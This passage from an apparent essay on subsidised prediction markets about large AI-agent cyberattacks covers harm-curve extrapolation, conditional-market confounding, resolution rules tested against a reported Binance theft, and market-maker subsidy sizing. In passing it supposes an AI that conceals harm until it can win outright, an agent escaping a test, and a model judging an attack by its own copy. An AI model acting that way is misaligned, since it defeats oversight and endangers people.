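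The extrapolation magnifies errors in the prices, and three-cent errors are common in a thin market. If the $1 billion contract had been priced at 12 cents, the same reasoning would have given 3.2% for $10 billion, and at 18 cents it would have given 7.2%.

One Manifold user has applied the idea to deaths, offering markets at a range of death tolls to trace a "curve of AI death". The user argues that markets on extinction behave like opinion polls because a correct YES can never pay. Wars and plagues roughly follow power laws, so the user assumes that AI disasters will too, and would like people to read the slope of the curve as investors read bond yields. It is still hard to define which deaths count as caused by AI. If a laboratory uses AI to design a virus that then leaks and kills ten million people, the user would weigh the AI's contribution against the staff's carelessness, but admits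 to having no settled rule.

Extending the curve from small harms to large ones assumes that the same process produces both. If it doesn't, the curve could overstate or understate the risk of large harms. It could overstate the risk because defenders learn from small attacks, so a run of $100 million losses might make a $10 billion loss less likely. It could understate the risk if a capable AI avoids causing visible harm until it can win outright, as some people who worry about extinction expect. There might then be some car accidents and stolen money, but no larger harms before extinction, and the curve would look reassuring until very late. The Manifold proposer considers that view overconfident. It may be, but a market in small harms can't settle the dispute, because both sides expect the small harms.

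The top-scoring tree question handles the first of these doubts well. It requires both the million deaths and a panel's later finding that the world's response hasn't reduced the risk of a repeat, so a disaster that scares governments into effective action doesn't count. The second condition makes YES less likely and adds another thing to argue about.

### Multiplying a chain

Another way to break up a question about a large event is to ask about each step that could lead to it. Suppose there is a 0.4 probability that, before 2029, anyone can download an AI agent able to run a large attack on its own. If that happens, there is a 0.25 probability that criminals use it to attack payment systems. If they do, there is a 0.1 probability that losses reach $10 billion before 2032. Multiplying these invented numbers gives the probability that all three steps happen, 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1%.

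This is the probability of one route. If the true probability for the sample question is 5%, other routes, such as a hostile government or an agent that escapes from a test, must account for the other four percentage points. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in a single plausible story will usually give a number that is too low for the whole question.

Small errors also compound. If every link should be 1.5 times as large, the links are 0.6, 0.375 and 0.15, and the product is 3.4%. If every link should be smaller by the same factor, the product is 0.3%. Either way, an error of a factor of 1.5 in each link makes the product wrong by a factor of about 3.4. When errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, they partly cancel three times out of four, leaving the product off by a factor of only 1.5. But the same few traders would probably price all three links after reading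 the same news, so a shared mistake about the pace of AI would shift every link in the same direction.

The more serious mistake is to multiply the standalone prices of the three events. The second number must be the chance that criminals attack payment systems given that the agent is available. If the attack can't happen without the agent, a market on the attack alone would trade at 10 cents (0.4 × 0.25). A market on the final loss by this route would trade at 1 cent, which already gives the 1% probability we want. Multiplying the three standalone prices gives 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.04%, which is 25 times too low.

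McCaslin and colleagues avoided multiplication by asking superforecasters about whole combinations of events. Their four best questions have 16 possible combinations of answers, and seven people estimated the probability of each combination and of extinction if it occurred. If all four bad outcomes happened, the group would consider extinction 10.7 times as likely as it does now, and if none did, 0.3 times as likely. Two of the seven had raised their overall estimate about fourfold since the earlier survey, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. Events in the intervening months may have caused these increases, or the exercise itself may have.

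### Conditional markets and causes

A conditional market directly prices one step in a chain of events. The exchange cancels every trade and returns the money unless a stated condition comes true, so a price of 25 cents means the event has a 25% chance if the condition holds. *Conditional Markets*, a set of slides by the economist Robin Hanson, the best-known advocate of these markets, shows how to make one from ordinary contracts, using troop movements and war as the example. The price of a contract that pays if both events happen, divided by the price of a contract that pays if the condition happens, gives the conditional probability. If "licensing law and major incident" costs 4.8 cents and "licensing law" costs 37.5 cents, the chance of an incident given the law is 12.8%.

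A conditional price is the right number for choosing sub-questions. A $100 million attack can serve as a warning of a $10 billion one if the two tend to occur together, even if the first doesn't cause the second. But someone deciding whether to pass a law needs to know what the law would cause, and a conditional price can be a very poor estimate of that.

The 12.8% comes from an invented case in which new evidence about AI agents may turn out to be alarming.

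| | Alarming evidence (25% chance) | Calm evidence (75% chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the licensing law passes | 90% | 20% |
| Risk of a major incident with the law | 20% | 2% |
| Risk of a major incident without it | 30% | 4% |

The law lowers the risk in both columns. But it passes with probability 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.375, and most of that comes from the alarming column. The risk given the law is therefore

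(0.25 × 0.9 × 20% + 0.75 × 0.2 × 2%) / 0.375 = 12.8%,

and the risk without it is

(0.25 × 0.1 × 30% + 0.75 × 0.8 × 4%) / 0.625 = 5.0%.

Passing the law regardless of the evidence would cut the overall risk from 10.5% to 6.5%, but a legislator comparing the two prices would conclude that licensing more than doubles the danger. The traders have made no mistake, because the evidence is alarming in 60% of the cases where the law passes, compared with 4% of the cases where it fails, and traders who ignored that would lose money.

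Observational studies have the same problem, as the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight pointed out in *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022). Dynomight later gave the example of vitamin D. People with high levels of it die at little more than half the rate of people with low levels, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke, and randomised trials suggest that the vitamin itself does little. Anders_H had made the general argument in 2015, in *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, and others have repeated it every few years since.

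### Attempts at a repair

In January 2026 Scott Alexander suggested in Astral Codex Ten that traders could bet on what the conditional prices will be just before the decision. In the example, everyone knows by the eve of the vote whether the evidence is alarming. If it is, the conditional prices are 20% with the law and 30% without it. Otherwise they are 2% and 4%. A market today on the eve-of-vote price with the law should therefore trade at 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 2% = 6.5%, and one on the price without it at 0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 4% = 10.5%. The difference of four percentage points is the law's true average effect. Alexander wasn't sure that this method would still work when a policy helps more in some circumstances than in others, and relied on AI systems that told him it would. It works in this example, where the law reduces the risk by ten points in the alarming case and two in the calm one.

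The repair works only if traders see the evidence before the vote. If legislators see it in a classified briefing and traders never do, the conditional prices on the eve of the vote are still 12.8% and 5.0%, and the extra markets correctly predict those misleading numbers. Alexander concedes that the repair can fail in a similar way if people act on private knowledge that no one has yet put together, or if a major event happens after the last price. The scheme also needs four markets instead of two, and he wondered whether there was a simpler way. Anyone who can wait until the eve of the vote can just read the two conditional prices then. A contract that settles on another market's price also gives its holder a reason to push that price on the settlement day, which takes very little money if the market is thin.

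A more ambitious answer is to base the decision on the market prices alone, so that hidden motives can't affect it. Hanson calls government by this method futarchy. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, Dynomight uses an example with two coins to argue that this doesn't help. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails. Traders bid on both, the organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price and pays $1 for heads, and everyone who bet on the other coin gets their money back. Coin A is the better choice, but a trader should pay more for coin B. If somebody discovers that B always lands tails, its price collapses and the bet is refunded, and if they discover that it always lands heads, the bet wins. Bolton Bailey ran this as a real market in which coin B's type was revealed a day before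 the close, and traders bid B far above A before the reveal.

Dynomight also proves that no payout formula can fix this as long as low prices cancel the bets. Suppose two traders agree about everything that happens when the market goes ahead and disagree only about what would have happened if it had been cancelled. Any formula gives them the same expected return, so they bid the same amount despite their different beliefs about the policy. A commenter on the post partly defends the markets, arguing that the distortion is strongest for options that are unlikely to win, because their buyers expect a refund, and fades as an option comes close to being chosen. The markets might then pick the best option while giving misleading numbers for the rest.

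Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts that the coin prices are biased but says this bias arises only when new information arrives after traders set a price and before someone decides. He would avoid it by announcing the decision just before making it and letting people with inside information trade. If the timing is uncertain, "wait" can be one of the options at each date. This works well for a company choosing between two suppliers on a fixed day, but less well for a licensing law, because legislators would have to decide their votes on public evidence alone or bet on their own legislation after a classified briefing.

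*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that these remedies fail even in principle. Its example is a half-billion-dollar bronze bull in Times Square. If traders believe that markets approve such a thing only when the economy is strong, then approval does signal a strong economy, the price conditional on approval is higher, and the bull gets built although it makes everyone slightly poorer. This can happen even if no outside decision-maker has private information. Traders could equally believe that building bulls is a sign of desperation, so the argument shows that such a superstition could sustain itself, not that it would be common. There is little evidence from practice. Ford once ran internal markets on whether customers would like a new car feature, conditional on the company testing it, and the cheaper contracts turned out to be priced much too high. Perhaps traders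 assumed that any feature worth testing had some merit. But Ford later said that some features in these markets had never been shown to customers, which may explain the result without any such reasoning.

Randomising decisions would remove the bias, as it does in medical trials. In *Decision Selection Bias* Hanson imagines rolling two dice and letting a coin decide the policy if both come up one. Mixing a few random decisions in with the ordinary ones achieves little. If a coin decided the licensing law 5% of the time, the two prices would be 12.4% and 5.3%, and licensing would still look dangerous. To remove the bias, the market has to pay out only when the coin decides and refund traders otherwise. Prices then reflect the policy's effect, but almost all bets are refunded, so anyone who wants to influence the decision can push the price at little risk. *Futarchy is parasitic* works through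 a case in which bets count 1% of the time and officials otherwise follow the higher price 80% of the time. A contractor could risk about 160 times the value of a government contract on manipulating the market and still break even. Randomisation is also politically unrealistic, since no parliament will decide a licensing law by tossing a coin.

Refunds are a problem for every conditional market, including well-designed ones about warning signs. The specialist described earlier expected to earn $20 from a month's study of the sample question. If the same trades were refunded unless a licensing law passed, and the law had a 37.5% chance of passing, the expected profit would be $7.50, with the money tied up just as long. A comment under *Conditional prediction markets are evidential, not causal* notes that traders have little reason to bet down a price that is too high when the condition probably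 won't be met. Splitting one question into "with the law" and "without the law" also divides its traders between two markets. A sponsor interested in licensing would do better to subsidise an ordinary market on whether the alarming evidence will appear, and to ask a panel how much the law would help if it does and if it doesn't.

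## Writing rules that settle the question

A contract pays according to its rules, which can differ greatly from what its title suggests. One Polymarket contract was on whether Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, would be out of power by a given date. Under its rules, he would also count as out of power if he were "prevented from fulfilling his duties". Astral Codex Ten points out that half an hour stuck in a lift might satisfy that. Sponsors want traders to study the risk, so the rules should need as little interpretation as possible.

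### A first draft for the sample question

In these rules an AI agent is software in which a trained model chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal.

1. Event: AI agents enter or disrupt computer systems without permission. They choose and carry out most of the steps between the first entry and the loss, and no person directs them step by step. A person may pick the target and start the agents.
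2. Loss: A single attack causes at least $10 billion in losses.
3. Source: A cybersecurity or law-enforcement agency of the United States, Britain or the European Union publishes findings that support both points above.
4. Deadline: The loss happens before 1 January 2032. Findings count if they appear by 30 June 2032. If none have appeared by then, the contract resolves NO.
5. Who decides: Three people named in the rules decide by majority. One investigates cyberattacks, one assesses losses for insurers and one is a retired judge. None of them may trade the contract.
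6. If the source disappears: An agency's legal successor takes its place. If no agency still publishes such findings, the three may rely on an investigator who is independent of the victim.

The fourth rule allows six extra months because an attack in the last week of 2031 could take until spring to investigate.

### Testing the draft on the Binance theft

The easiest way to find gaps in a draft is to apply it to a past event. On 29 October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, with some help from a hijacked AI tool. That is below $10 billion, so suppose the contract's threshold were $5 billion.

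The attack on Binance started in June, when an engineer who wanted an AI coding tool clicked on a malicious advertisement and downloaded a tampered installer, according to Landymore (2026) in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*. Binance replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned who worked on the company's wallets. In September one of them posed as a recruiter and sent a second engineer a coding test containing malware. On 20 October, according to Constantin (2026) in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, the attackers used the AI tool and the second engineer's computer to take over the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a script against the service that signs transfers.

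Whether this counts depends on a few words in the rule. The loss figures below come from *Binance CEO says 'months-long campaign' led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026), *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) and *Binance reveals hackers used fake job interviews, malicious code in $6-bn heist* (AFP, 2026).

| Possible wording | Met? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion taken | Yes | The thieves took $6.34 billion |
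| $5 billion lost, net of court-approved seizures | Yes, just | Seizures of $1.2 billion leave about $5.1 billion |
| $5 billion lost, net of all frozen money | No | Other platforms helped freeze $2.85 billion, leaving about $3.5 billion |
| $5 billion lost by customers | No | Binance replaced 98% of the assets from its own funds |
| An attack involving AI | Yes | The attackers used an internal AI tool |
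| An attack that AI made possible | Unknown | They might have reached the two developers without it |
| AI agents chose and carried out most steps | No, on current evidence | AI has a known role in only one step |

The second rule therefore has to define "losses". A workable definition is the value of whatever the attackers took, at the moment they took it, plus the cost of repairs and interrupted business, without subtracting any recovery, refund or insurance payment. A figure that subtracts recoveries might matter more to banks deciding on a defence, but it could keep changing for years while courts and exchanges try to recover the money.

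The AI wording matters even more. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues that the novelty was the victim's AI rather than the attacker's. The other steps were a poisoned installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission, and "None of it required a model". If Segal is right, the question resolves NO under the draft. But "most" would be ambiguous in a closer case, because the number of steps in an attack depends on how finely someone divides it. A better rule would name the stages and require that the agents spread from the first computer and triggered the loss on their own.

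The rules also have to separate agents from ordinary automation. After the theft, the money moved through about 12,000 wallets so quickly that people suspected AI agents. According to Radar Digital's *Binance* (2026), the analysis firm Elliptic found transfers at regular intervals, preset amounts and repeated failures, all consistent with conventional programs. (This was laundering, which came after the loss, so the draft would ignore it anyway.)

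A looser source rule could have reversed the answer. The Khamenei contract relied on "a consensus of credible reporting", but credible outlets print headlines that claim more than their articles support. Under the headline *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*, Constantin (2026) wrote that the use of AI is unconfirmed and reflects the opinion of security experts. Under a looser rule, anyone holding YES contracts would submit that headline to the judges as evidence.

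Incident databases aren't a safe substitute. The OECD monitor entry *AI-Assisted Code Review Fails to Detect Vulnerability, Enabling $100 Million Bitcoin Theft* (2026) treats a theft as an AI incident because a wallet maker's AI review had missed the flaw that the thieves exploited, so a theft can count without any AI attacking anything. OECD's *AI-Driven Attacks Fuel Major Crypto Thefts in 2026* (2026) applies the label "AI-driven" to more than $600 million of thefts in which, according to its summary, AI helped with deepfakes, deception and scanning for weaknesses. AI writes these summaries, and the site warns readers not to report them as the OECD's official view.

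The draft's stricter source rule has the opposite problem, because it can produce a wrong NO. The FBI announcement quoted in Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* blames North Korea for stealing "more than $6 billion". An agency can establish who stole the money and how much they took without working out what an AI did. If a real attack by AI agents produced only a statement like that, the draft would resolve NO. The third rule should therefore also accept technical reports from outside investigators, such as the security company that Binance has hired to check its findings, and from the developer of the model involved. The developer has an obvious reason to keep quiet, so its silence should not count as evidence either way.

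"A single attack" needs a definition too. Greig's second report also covers FaceStealer, a North Korean campaign that took more than $400 million over 18 months by luring people into fake video meetings, sometimes with AI-made deepfakes. To resolve the $100 million incident question from the previous section, somebody would have to decide whether this was one attack or dozens. The rules could add victims' losses together only when they follow from the same break-in or malicious program, within 30 days.

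### Four tests for a contract

An appendix to *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* gives four requirements for a workable contract: anyone can check the outcome, the data keep appearing and are measured the same way until the contract ends, the quantity is too large for a trader to shift, and people care enough to trade. A contract on whether AI will have caused sales of Cheerios to double by 2030 fails the first requirement, because nobody can observe what sales would have been without AI. "An attack that AI made possible" fails for the same reason, whereas an investigator might find in a log that "AI agents triggered the loss."

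The table applies the tests to the capability and incident questions from the previous section and to a question on whether official American statistics will show fewer than a stated number of people employed as bookkeepers.

| Test | Capability: an agent takes over a defended test network | Incident: agents cause a $100 million attack | Labour: fewer bookkeepers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable | Yes, if the institute publishes the result | The loss usually, the AI's role often not | Yes, by reading one number |
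| Stable | Weak, since one institute can change or drop its test | Weak, since agencies choose what to publish | Strong, though officials sometimes redraw job categories |
| Hard to game | Moderate, since a developer can train for the test or stay away | Moderate, since victims influence the loss figure | Strong, since no trader can hire or fire enough people |
| Holds attention | Probably, among people who follow AI | Yes, after each large attack | Poor so far |

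The labour question easily passes three of the tests but fails the fourth. Empiricrafting acknowledges that unemployment contracts have so far failed to attract traders, but argues that the reasons are fixable. A subsidy may well help attract traders, but it can't make an agency publish what an AI did, so a sponsor should make sure a question passes the other three tests before spending anything on the fourth. The proposed labour contracts also refer to the figures released in a given year, which avoids arguments about when the statisticians collected them.

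The capability contracts suggested in the same post are weaker. One would depend on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark (a standard set of tasks for comparing AI systems), and another on Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Success at the coffee test is easy to recognise, but no one publishes an official annual result, so the sponsor would have to pay someone to run the test, choose the kitchens and decide how many spilled cups are allowed.

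### AI measures that wear out

Kalshi's weekly contracts on the best AI use Arena, a leaderboard on which people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Asterisk objects that AI experts do not consider Arena a credible measure, because it records votes rather than scores on objective tasks. The contracts are easy to resolve, but a model can win by giving answers that voters like, so a sponsor who wants to know about hacking ability learns very little from the result.

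Objective benchmarks have a shorter useful life. Once models solve nearly every task, the benchmark is saturated and score differences between the leaders become noise. Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks and two models each have a true success rate of 97%. Each measured score has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points, or about four tasks. A contract on which model comes first is then close to a coin toss, however much research traders do.

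SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, failed in a less obvious way. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, as the research group Epoch AI recounts in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems during training, which raises scores, and many of the checks OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, which lowers them. If, say, 30 of 500 checks reject every correct fix except the one on file, a model that solves each bug in its own way can reach only 94%. A contract with a 95% threshold would then pay out only if a model had memorised some of the expected answers.

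A sponsor can reduce these risks by specifying the benchmark version, who runs it and how many attempts a model gets, and by keeping the threshold well below the highest score a model could legitimately reach. The rules should also state what happens if the publisher withdraws the benchmark. Using the last score from before the withdrawal is simple, but it can reward the contamination that caused the withdrawal. Running a private set of fresh tasks costs more but gives a better answer.

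### Who makes the decision

At Kalshi, a staff member decides whether events satisfied the rules, while on Manifold the person who wrote the question usually decides. Question writers know what they meant, which helps when the wording is vague, but they may have bet on the outcome.

Polymarket leaves disputes to holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA, who stake their tokens on an answer. Voters on the losing side forfeit tokens to the winners, so each voter tries to pick the answer that the others will pick, and the true answer is usually the obvious choice. Holders also want outsiders to trust the system, because their tokens lose value otherwise. If somebody buys tokens to force through a false answer, other holders can profit by voting against it, as long as they expect enough others to do the same.

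According to Astral Codex Ten, that last condition failed in a market on whether Ukraine would agree to an American mineral deal. In February the two countries seemed to have agreed, but the voters decided that this fell short of a full agreement, and the deal then collapsed. In March a group holding YES contracts asked for the question to be decided again, while Polymarket's staff were away and few people were voting. With two minutes left, an employee appeared and recommended NO. Voters normally follow such a recommendation, but they had no time to switch. Polymarket then changed its recommendation to match the likely result, and the final vote was 99% YES.

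The confusion over whether President Zelensky had worn a suit was more honest. Traders had bet more than $100 million on whether Zelensky, who has dressed in military style throughout the war, would wear a suit. He wore a dark jacket to the Pope's funeral, most news organisations declined to call it a suit, and the voters said NO. Over the following months he wore similar outfits, and journalists began calling them suits. The voters were supposed to follow both their own precedent and the media consensus, which now conflicted, and they changed sides several times before settling on NO.

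Astral Codex Ten counts the mineral deal as the only real breakdown among its cases and attributes the others to ambiguous rules. Polymarket resolves about a thousand markets a month and Kalshi nearly five thousand, so a few bad disputes are unsurprising. But most of those markets are on familiar kinds of questions, such as the score of a match. Contracts on AI agents have no such history, so the failure rate for football markets is of little use in predicting how often they will fail.

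### Precise rules and broad ones

More precision would have helped with the suit, but precise rules can force a wrong answer. Polymarket's market on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad relied on maps from the Institute for the Study of War. A few hours before resolution, when the price was close to zero, the institute's map changed to show the town under Russian control. Polymarket resolved the contract YES, and the false advance then disappeared from the map. The institute said the edit was unapproved and fired a staff member.

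Kalshi had a milder version of this problem with a market on the size of the Oscars audience. The rules required a figure from a major news source. The New York Times published a preliminary number without labelling it as preliminary, then published a higher, correct one the next day, and Kalshi paid out on the first number.

Counting a published finding only if it still stands 30 days later would have dealt with both cases. Traders would wait another month for their money, which is a minor delay on a five-year contract but a major one on a weekly market. The sample question should include this rule.

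A contract's definition can also miss what the question was meant to measure, even when its source is accurate. A press release could settle the contract on OpenAI announcing AGI, mentioned earlier, without any change in what the models can do. In January 2026 American forces bombed Venezuela and seized its president, and the US government said it would run the country. Polymarket had defined an invasion as an offensive "intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela", and resolved its invasion market NO because the troops did not seem to be trying to take territory.

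Broad rules let a judge avoid such results, but then traders have to predict the judge. A little algebra shows how much this matters for an unlikely event. Let p be the chance that a qualifying attack happens, a the chance that the contract resolves YES if it does, and b the chance that the contract resolves YES if it doesn't. Leaving aside everything else that affects prices, the contract is worth

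pa + (1 − p)b.

Suppose strict rules recognise only 60% of real cases, because agencies often never publish what the AI did, and produce a false YES 0.5% of the time. Suppose broad rules recognise 95% of real cases but produce a false YES 5% of the time. (All four figures are invented.)

| | Price if the real chance is 5% | Price if the real chance is 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rules | 3.5 cents | 9.4 cents |
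| Broad rules | 9.5 cents | 18.5 cents |

The banks in the earlier example should buy their defence if the chance of an attack is above 10%. If they read the price as the probability, they will stay undefended under strict rules even when the real chance is 15%, and under broad rules they will buy as soon as the real chance passes 5.6%. They could correct for this if they knew a and b, but nobody knows those values.

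For the sample question, false positives are the more dangerous error. Under the broad rules, the price would stay at its starting level of 5 cents even if every trader were certain that no attack was coming, because a NO contract would be worth only 95 cents. Doubt about the rules also drives away the experts the sponsor is paying to attract. An expert on malware has no special insight into how token holders will read the word "most", and may prefer to leave the market to traders who specialise in interpreting rules.

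### Panels and AI judges

A named panel, as in the draft, can apply broad wording with less uncertainty if it shows traders how it thinks before trading opens. Its members could publish rulings, with reasons, on a dozen test cases, including Binance, FaceStealer and the wallet theft in the OECD's monitor. The sponsor would have to pay the members until 2032 and name replacements in case someone dies, resigns or takes a job at an AI company. Finding experts without a stake in the answer may be hard, since many of the people who understand these attacks work for AI developers, insurers or possible victims.

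A sponsor who uses an existing exchange can't simply appoint its own judges, but it can ask the exchange to name the panel's published ruling as the source for settling the question. The exchange's staff or token voters then only have to read the ruling.

AI could take over some of the work. Astral Codex Ten reports a proposal to train language models on good rules and have them write out many unusual cases, a job that bores people, though it expects a model to invent something at some point. A model could also act as the judge. If the rules fixed the model, its instructions and the documents it would read, traders could test it on imaginary attacks before risking any money, far more times than a human panel would tolerate. But the developer might retire the model before 2032, and a trader might plant misleading articles for it to find. On the sample question, the model might have to rule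 on an attack by another copy of itself. A sensible arrangement could be for a model to give the first ruling, with an appeal to the panel.

Some cases will still have no right answer. The sponsor could promise to pay both sides in those cases, which costs an extra $1 for each pair of YES and NO contracts. This reassures honest traders, but it also gives every losing trader a reason to argue that the case was unclear, so the panel should decide when the promise applies.

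## Paying for liquidity and sizing the subsidy

A sponsor can spend its money in two main ways. It can run a market maker, a person or program that stands ready to buy and sell, and accept losing money to better-informed traders. Or it can pay other people to keep offers open. Running a market maker is easier to budget for, because a formula links the most the sponsor can lose to what a trader can earn from better information.

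### A market maker with a capped loss

In an ordinary market, someone with private information may find nobody willing to trade, as the no-trade theorem implies. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) proposes a way to buy that information anyway. The sponsor uses a scoring rule, a formula that pays a forecaster according to the probability they gave to what happened. Anyone may replace the current forecast at any time if they pay the previous forecaster according to the rule. The sponsor therefore pays only the last forecaster, however many came before.

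Under the logarithmic version, a forecaster who moves the probability from p to q receives b ln(q/p) if the answer is YES and b ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)] if it is NO. A negative amount is a loss. The sponsor chooses b, a sum of money. Suppose b is $10,000 and the sample question starts at 5%. One trader raises the probability to 15% and a second lowers it to 10%. If the attack happens, the first gains $10,986 and the second loses $4,055, so the sponsor pays $6,931, the same as it would have paid a single trader for moving the probability directly from 5% to 10%. If no attack happens, the first loses $1,112, the second gains $572, and the sponsor gains $541 after rounding.

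Traders don't have to think about scores, because the same arrangement works as a program that sells contracts. This is the logarithmic market scoring rule, or LMSR. Chen and Pennock (2007), in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, write it as a cost function. If the program has sold y YES contracts and n NO contracts, then

C = b ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)).

A trader pays the difference between C after the trade and C before it. The price of one more YES contract is the slope of C as y rises:

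price = e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)).

When y and n are equal, the price is 50 cents. To start at 5 cents with b = $10,000, the sponsor sets y to 0 and n to 29,444, as if the program had already sold that many NO contracts. Then e^(y/b) is 1, e^(n/b) is 19, and the price is 1/(1 + 19) of a dollar, or 5 cents.

A trader who believes the chance is 15% will keep buying YES until the price reaches 15 cents. The trader buys about 12,098 contracts, which raises C from $29,957 to $31,070, and so pays about $1,112, or 9.2 cents per contract. At a 15% chance, the contracts are worth $1,815 on average, for an expected gain of about $702. In the order book shown at the start, the same trader could have bought only 2,500 contracts below 15 cents, for an expected gain of $180.

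The sponsor loses most if traders push the price all the way to the right answer before the contract resolves. If the price starts at p, this maximum loss is b ln(1/p) when the answer is YES and b ln[1/(1 − p)] when it is NO, regardless of how many traders take part or how much they trade. For the sample question, the maximum is about $29,960 for YES and $513 for NO. If the price starts at 50%, it is b ln 2, or $6,931, for either answer.

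*Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) shows that sponsors minimise their expected payments by starting the market at their own belief. If 5% is right, a 5% start costs at most 0.05 × $29,957 + 0.95 × $513 = $1,985 on average. A 50% start has a worst loss less than a quarter as large, but it costs the full $6,931 whatever happens, once traders are certain of the answer. The first trader would move the price from 50% to 5% and expect to gain $4,946, and the sponsor would learn only that huge cyberattacks are unlikely.

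The LMSR spread beyond economics departments. *Mathematical Foundations for Social Computing* (Chen, Ghosh et al., 2016) lists the forecasting companies Consensus Point and Inkling and the academic projects SciCast and Good Judgment among the users of Hanson's market makers. Blockchain exchanges later reused the idea for trading cryptocurrencies (Aldridge, *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, 2026).

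### Choosing b

A larger b makes the price harder to move, so a trader can buy more contracts before the price reaches their own estimate. It also raises the sponsor's possible loss proportionally. *Comparing Prediction Market Structures, With an Application to Market Making* (Brahma, Das and Magdon-Ismail, 2010) reports that people consider setting b something of a "black art", because one number controls the loss, the liquidity and how fast the price adapts.

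If b is too small, the price moves a lot even when nobody has learned anything. Suppose traders on average put the probability at 5%, but one of them occasionally buys or sells 1,000 contracts. These trades move the price between 4.5 and 5.5 cents if b is $10,000, and between 1.9 and 12.5 cents if b is $1,000. The upward moves are larger than the downward ones, so a reader who averages the prices will get an estimate above 5%.

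Brahma and colleagues also built a rival market maker that learns from trades. In their experiment, volunteers watched a two-dimensional random walk and traded on its horizontal movement in one market and its vertical movement in the other, with a different market maker in each. The rival gave steadier prices and had a smaller expected loss for the same liquidity, but its losses have no cap, and most sponsors will want one on a question whose answer could arrive overnight.

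The gain of the trader who believes 15% offers a less arbitrary way to choose b. It equals

b × [0.15 ln(0.15/0.05) + 0.85 ln(0.85/0.95)] = b × 0.07025.

The quantity in brackets is the relative entropy of the two beliefs, or Kullback-Leibler divergence, which McCaslin and colleagues used to score sub-questions. If the research needed to reach the 15% estimate costs $1,000, b has to be about $14,200 for the trader to break even.

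That assumes the trader knows in advance what the research will find. *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information* works out the expected profit as it looks beforehand, and gets b times the mutual information between the research and the outcome, which is the average relative entropy over everything the research might show. Suppose, as in the banks' example, that there is a 0.2 chance it will point to 15% and a 0.8 chance it will point to 2.5%. The second finding is worth much less, because a trader can't make much by selling a 5-cent contract that should cost 2.5 cents. The average is

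0.2 × 0.07025 + 0.8 × 0.0080 = 0.02045,

and covering $1,000 of research now takes a b of about $48,900.

| b | Most the sponsor can lose if YES | Most it can lose if NO | Cost of pushing the price from 5 to 9.5 cents | Expected gain of a trader who believes 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $2,996 | $51 | $49 | $70 |
| $10,000 | $29,957 | $513 | $485 | $702 |
| $14,200 | $42,539 | $728 | $689 | $998 |
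| $48,900 | $146,491 | $2,508 | $2,373 | $3,435 |

The fourth column is discouraging. Moving the midpoint to 9.5% cost $195 in the original order book, and a sponsor who risks $30,000 raises that cost to only $485.

Small disagreements are the most expensive to reward. The specialist who spent a month on the sample question and put the chance at 8% could expect to earn $20 from the order book. With b at $10,000, the expected earnings rise to $81. Paying even $5,000 for the month would require a b of about $619,000 and put $1.85 million at risk, more than the $1 million ceiling on what the banks should pay.

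These figures are also minimums. They assume a trader who doesn't mind an 85% chance of losing the whole stake, and they ignore the cost of leaving money in the market for years. If two researchers make the same discovery, only the first gets paid, because the second finds the price already at 15 cents. Anyone who fears being second will want a larger subsidy before starting.

### Where the subsidy goes

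Suppose the price is still 5 cents when news breaks of a $10 billion attack by AI agents. The first trader to see the headline can buy YES from the program until the price reaches 99 cents. With b at $10,000, that trader will gain $29,857, nearly the whole subsidy, for seeing the news first.

This can be the main cost even on average. In the research example, the sponsor's expected payments over the life of the contract are b times 0.1985, while the researcher's expected profit is b times 0.02045, or 10.3% of the total. The other 90% goes to people who trade as the answer becomes obvious, whether suddenly after an attack or gradually as the deadline approaches without one. (The incident question scored 10.3% in the earlier section for the same reason, since both calculations divide the information gained by the uncertainty at the start.)

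The post on the price of information suggests lowering b once key facts become public. For the sample question, the program could stop trading as soon as one of several named news agencies reports a qualifying attack. If research had already raised the price to 15 cents by then, the sponsor would lose $10,986 instead of $29,957. Traders would have to know about the stop in advance. Someone would also need the authority to restart the program, because a false report could shut it down.

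Moallemi, Robinson and Zhu (2026), in *Uniform-Loss Automated Market Making for Prediction Markets*, treat the timing more generally. They point out that the LMSR caps the sponsor's total loss but doesn't set how that loss is distributed across prices or over the market's life. With b at $10,000, new information that moves the price by one percentage point costs the sponsor about $2 when the price is 50 cents and about $10 when it is 5 cents. They design market makers whose expected loss is the same share of the pool at every price, and show how to adjust liquidity over time to follow a chosen spending plan. A sponsor could use this to spend most of the money in the months before the banks decide on their defence. But their model assumes that prices move gradually, without jumps, which is more realistic for an election count than for a cyberattack.

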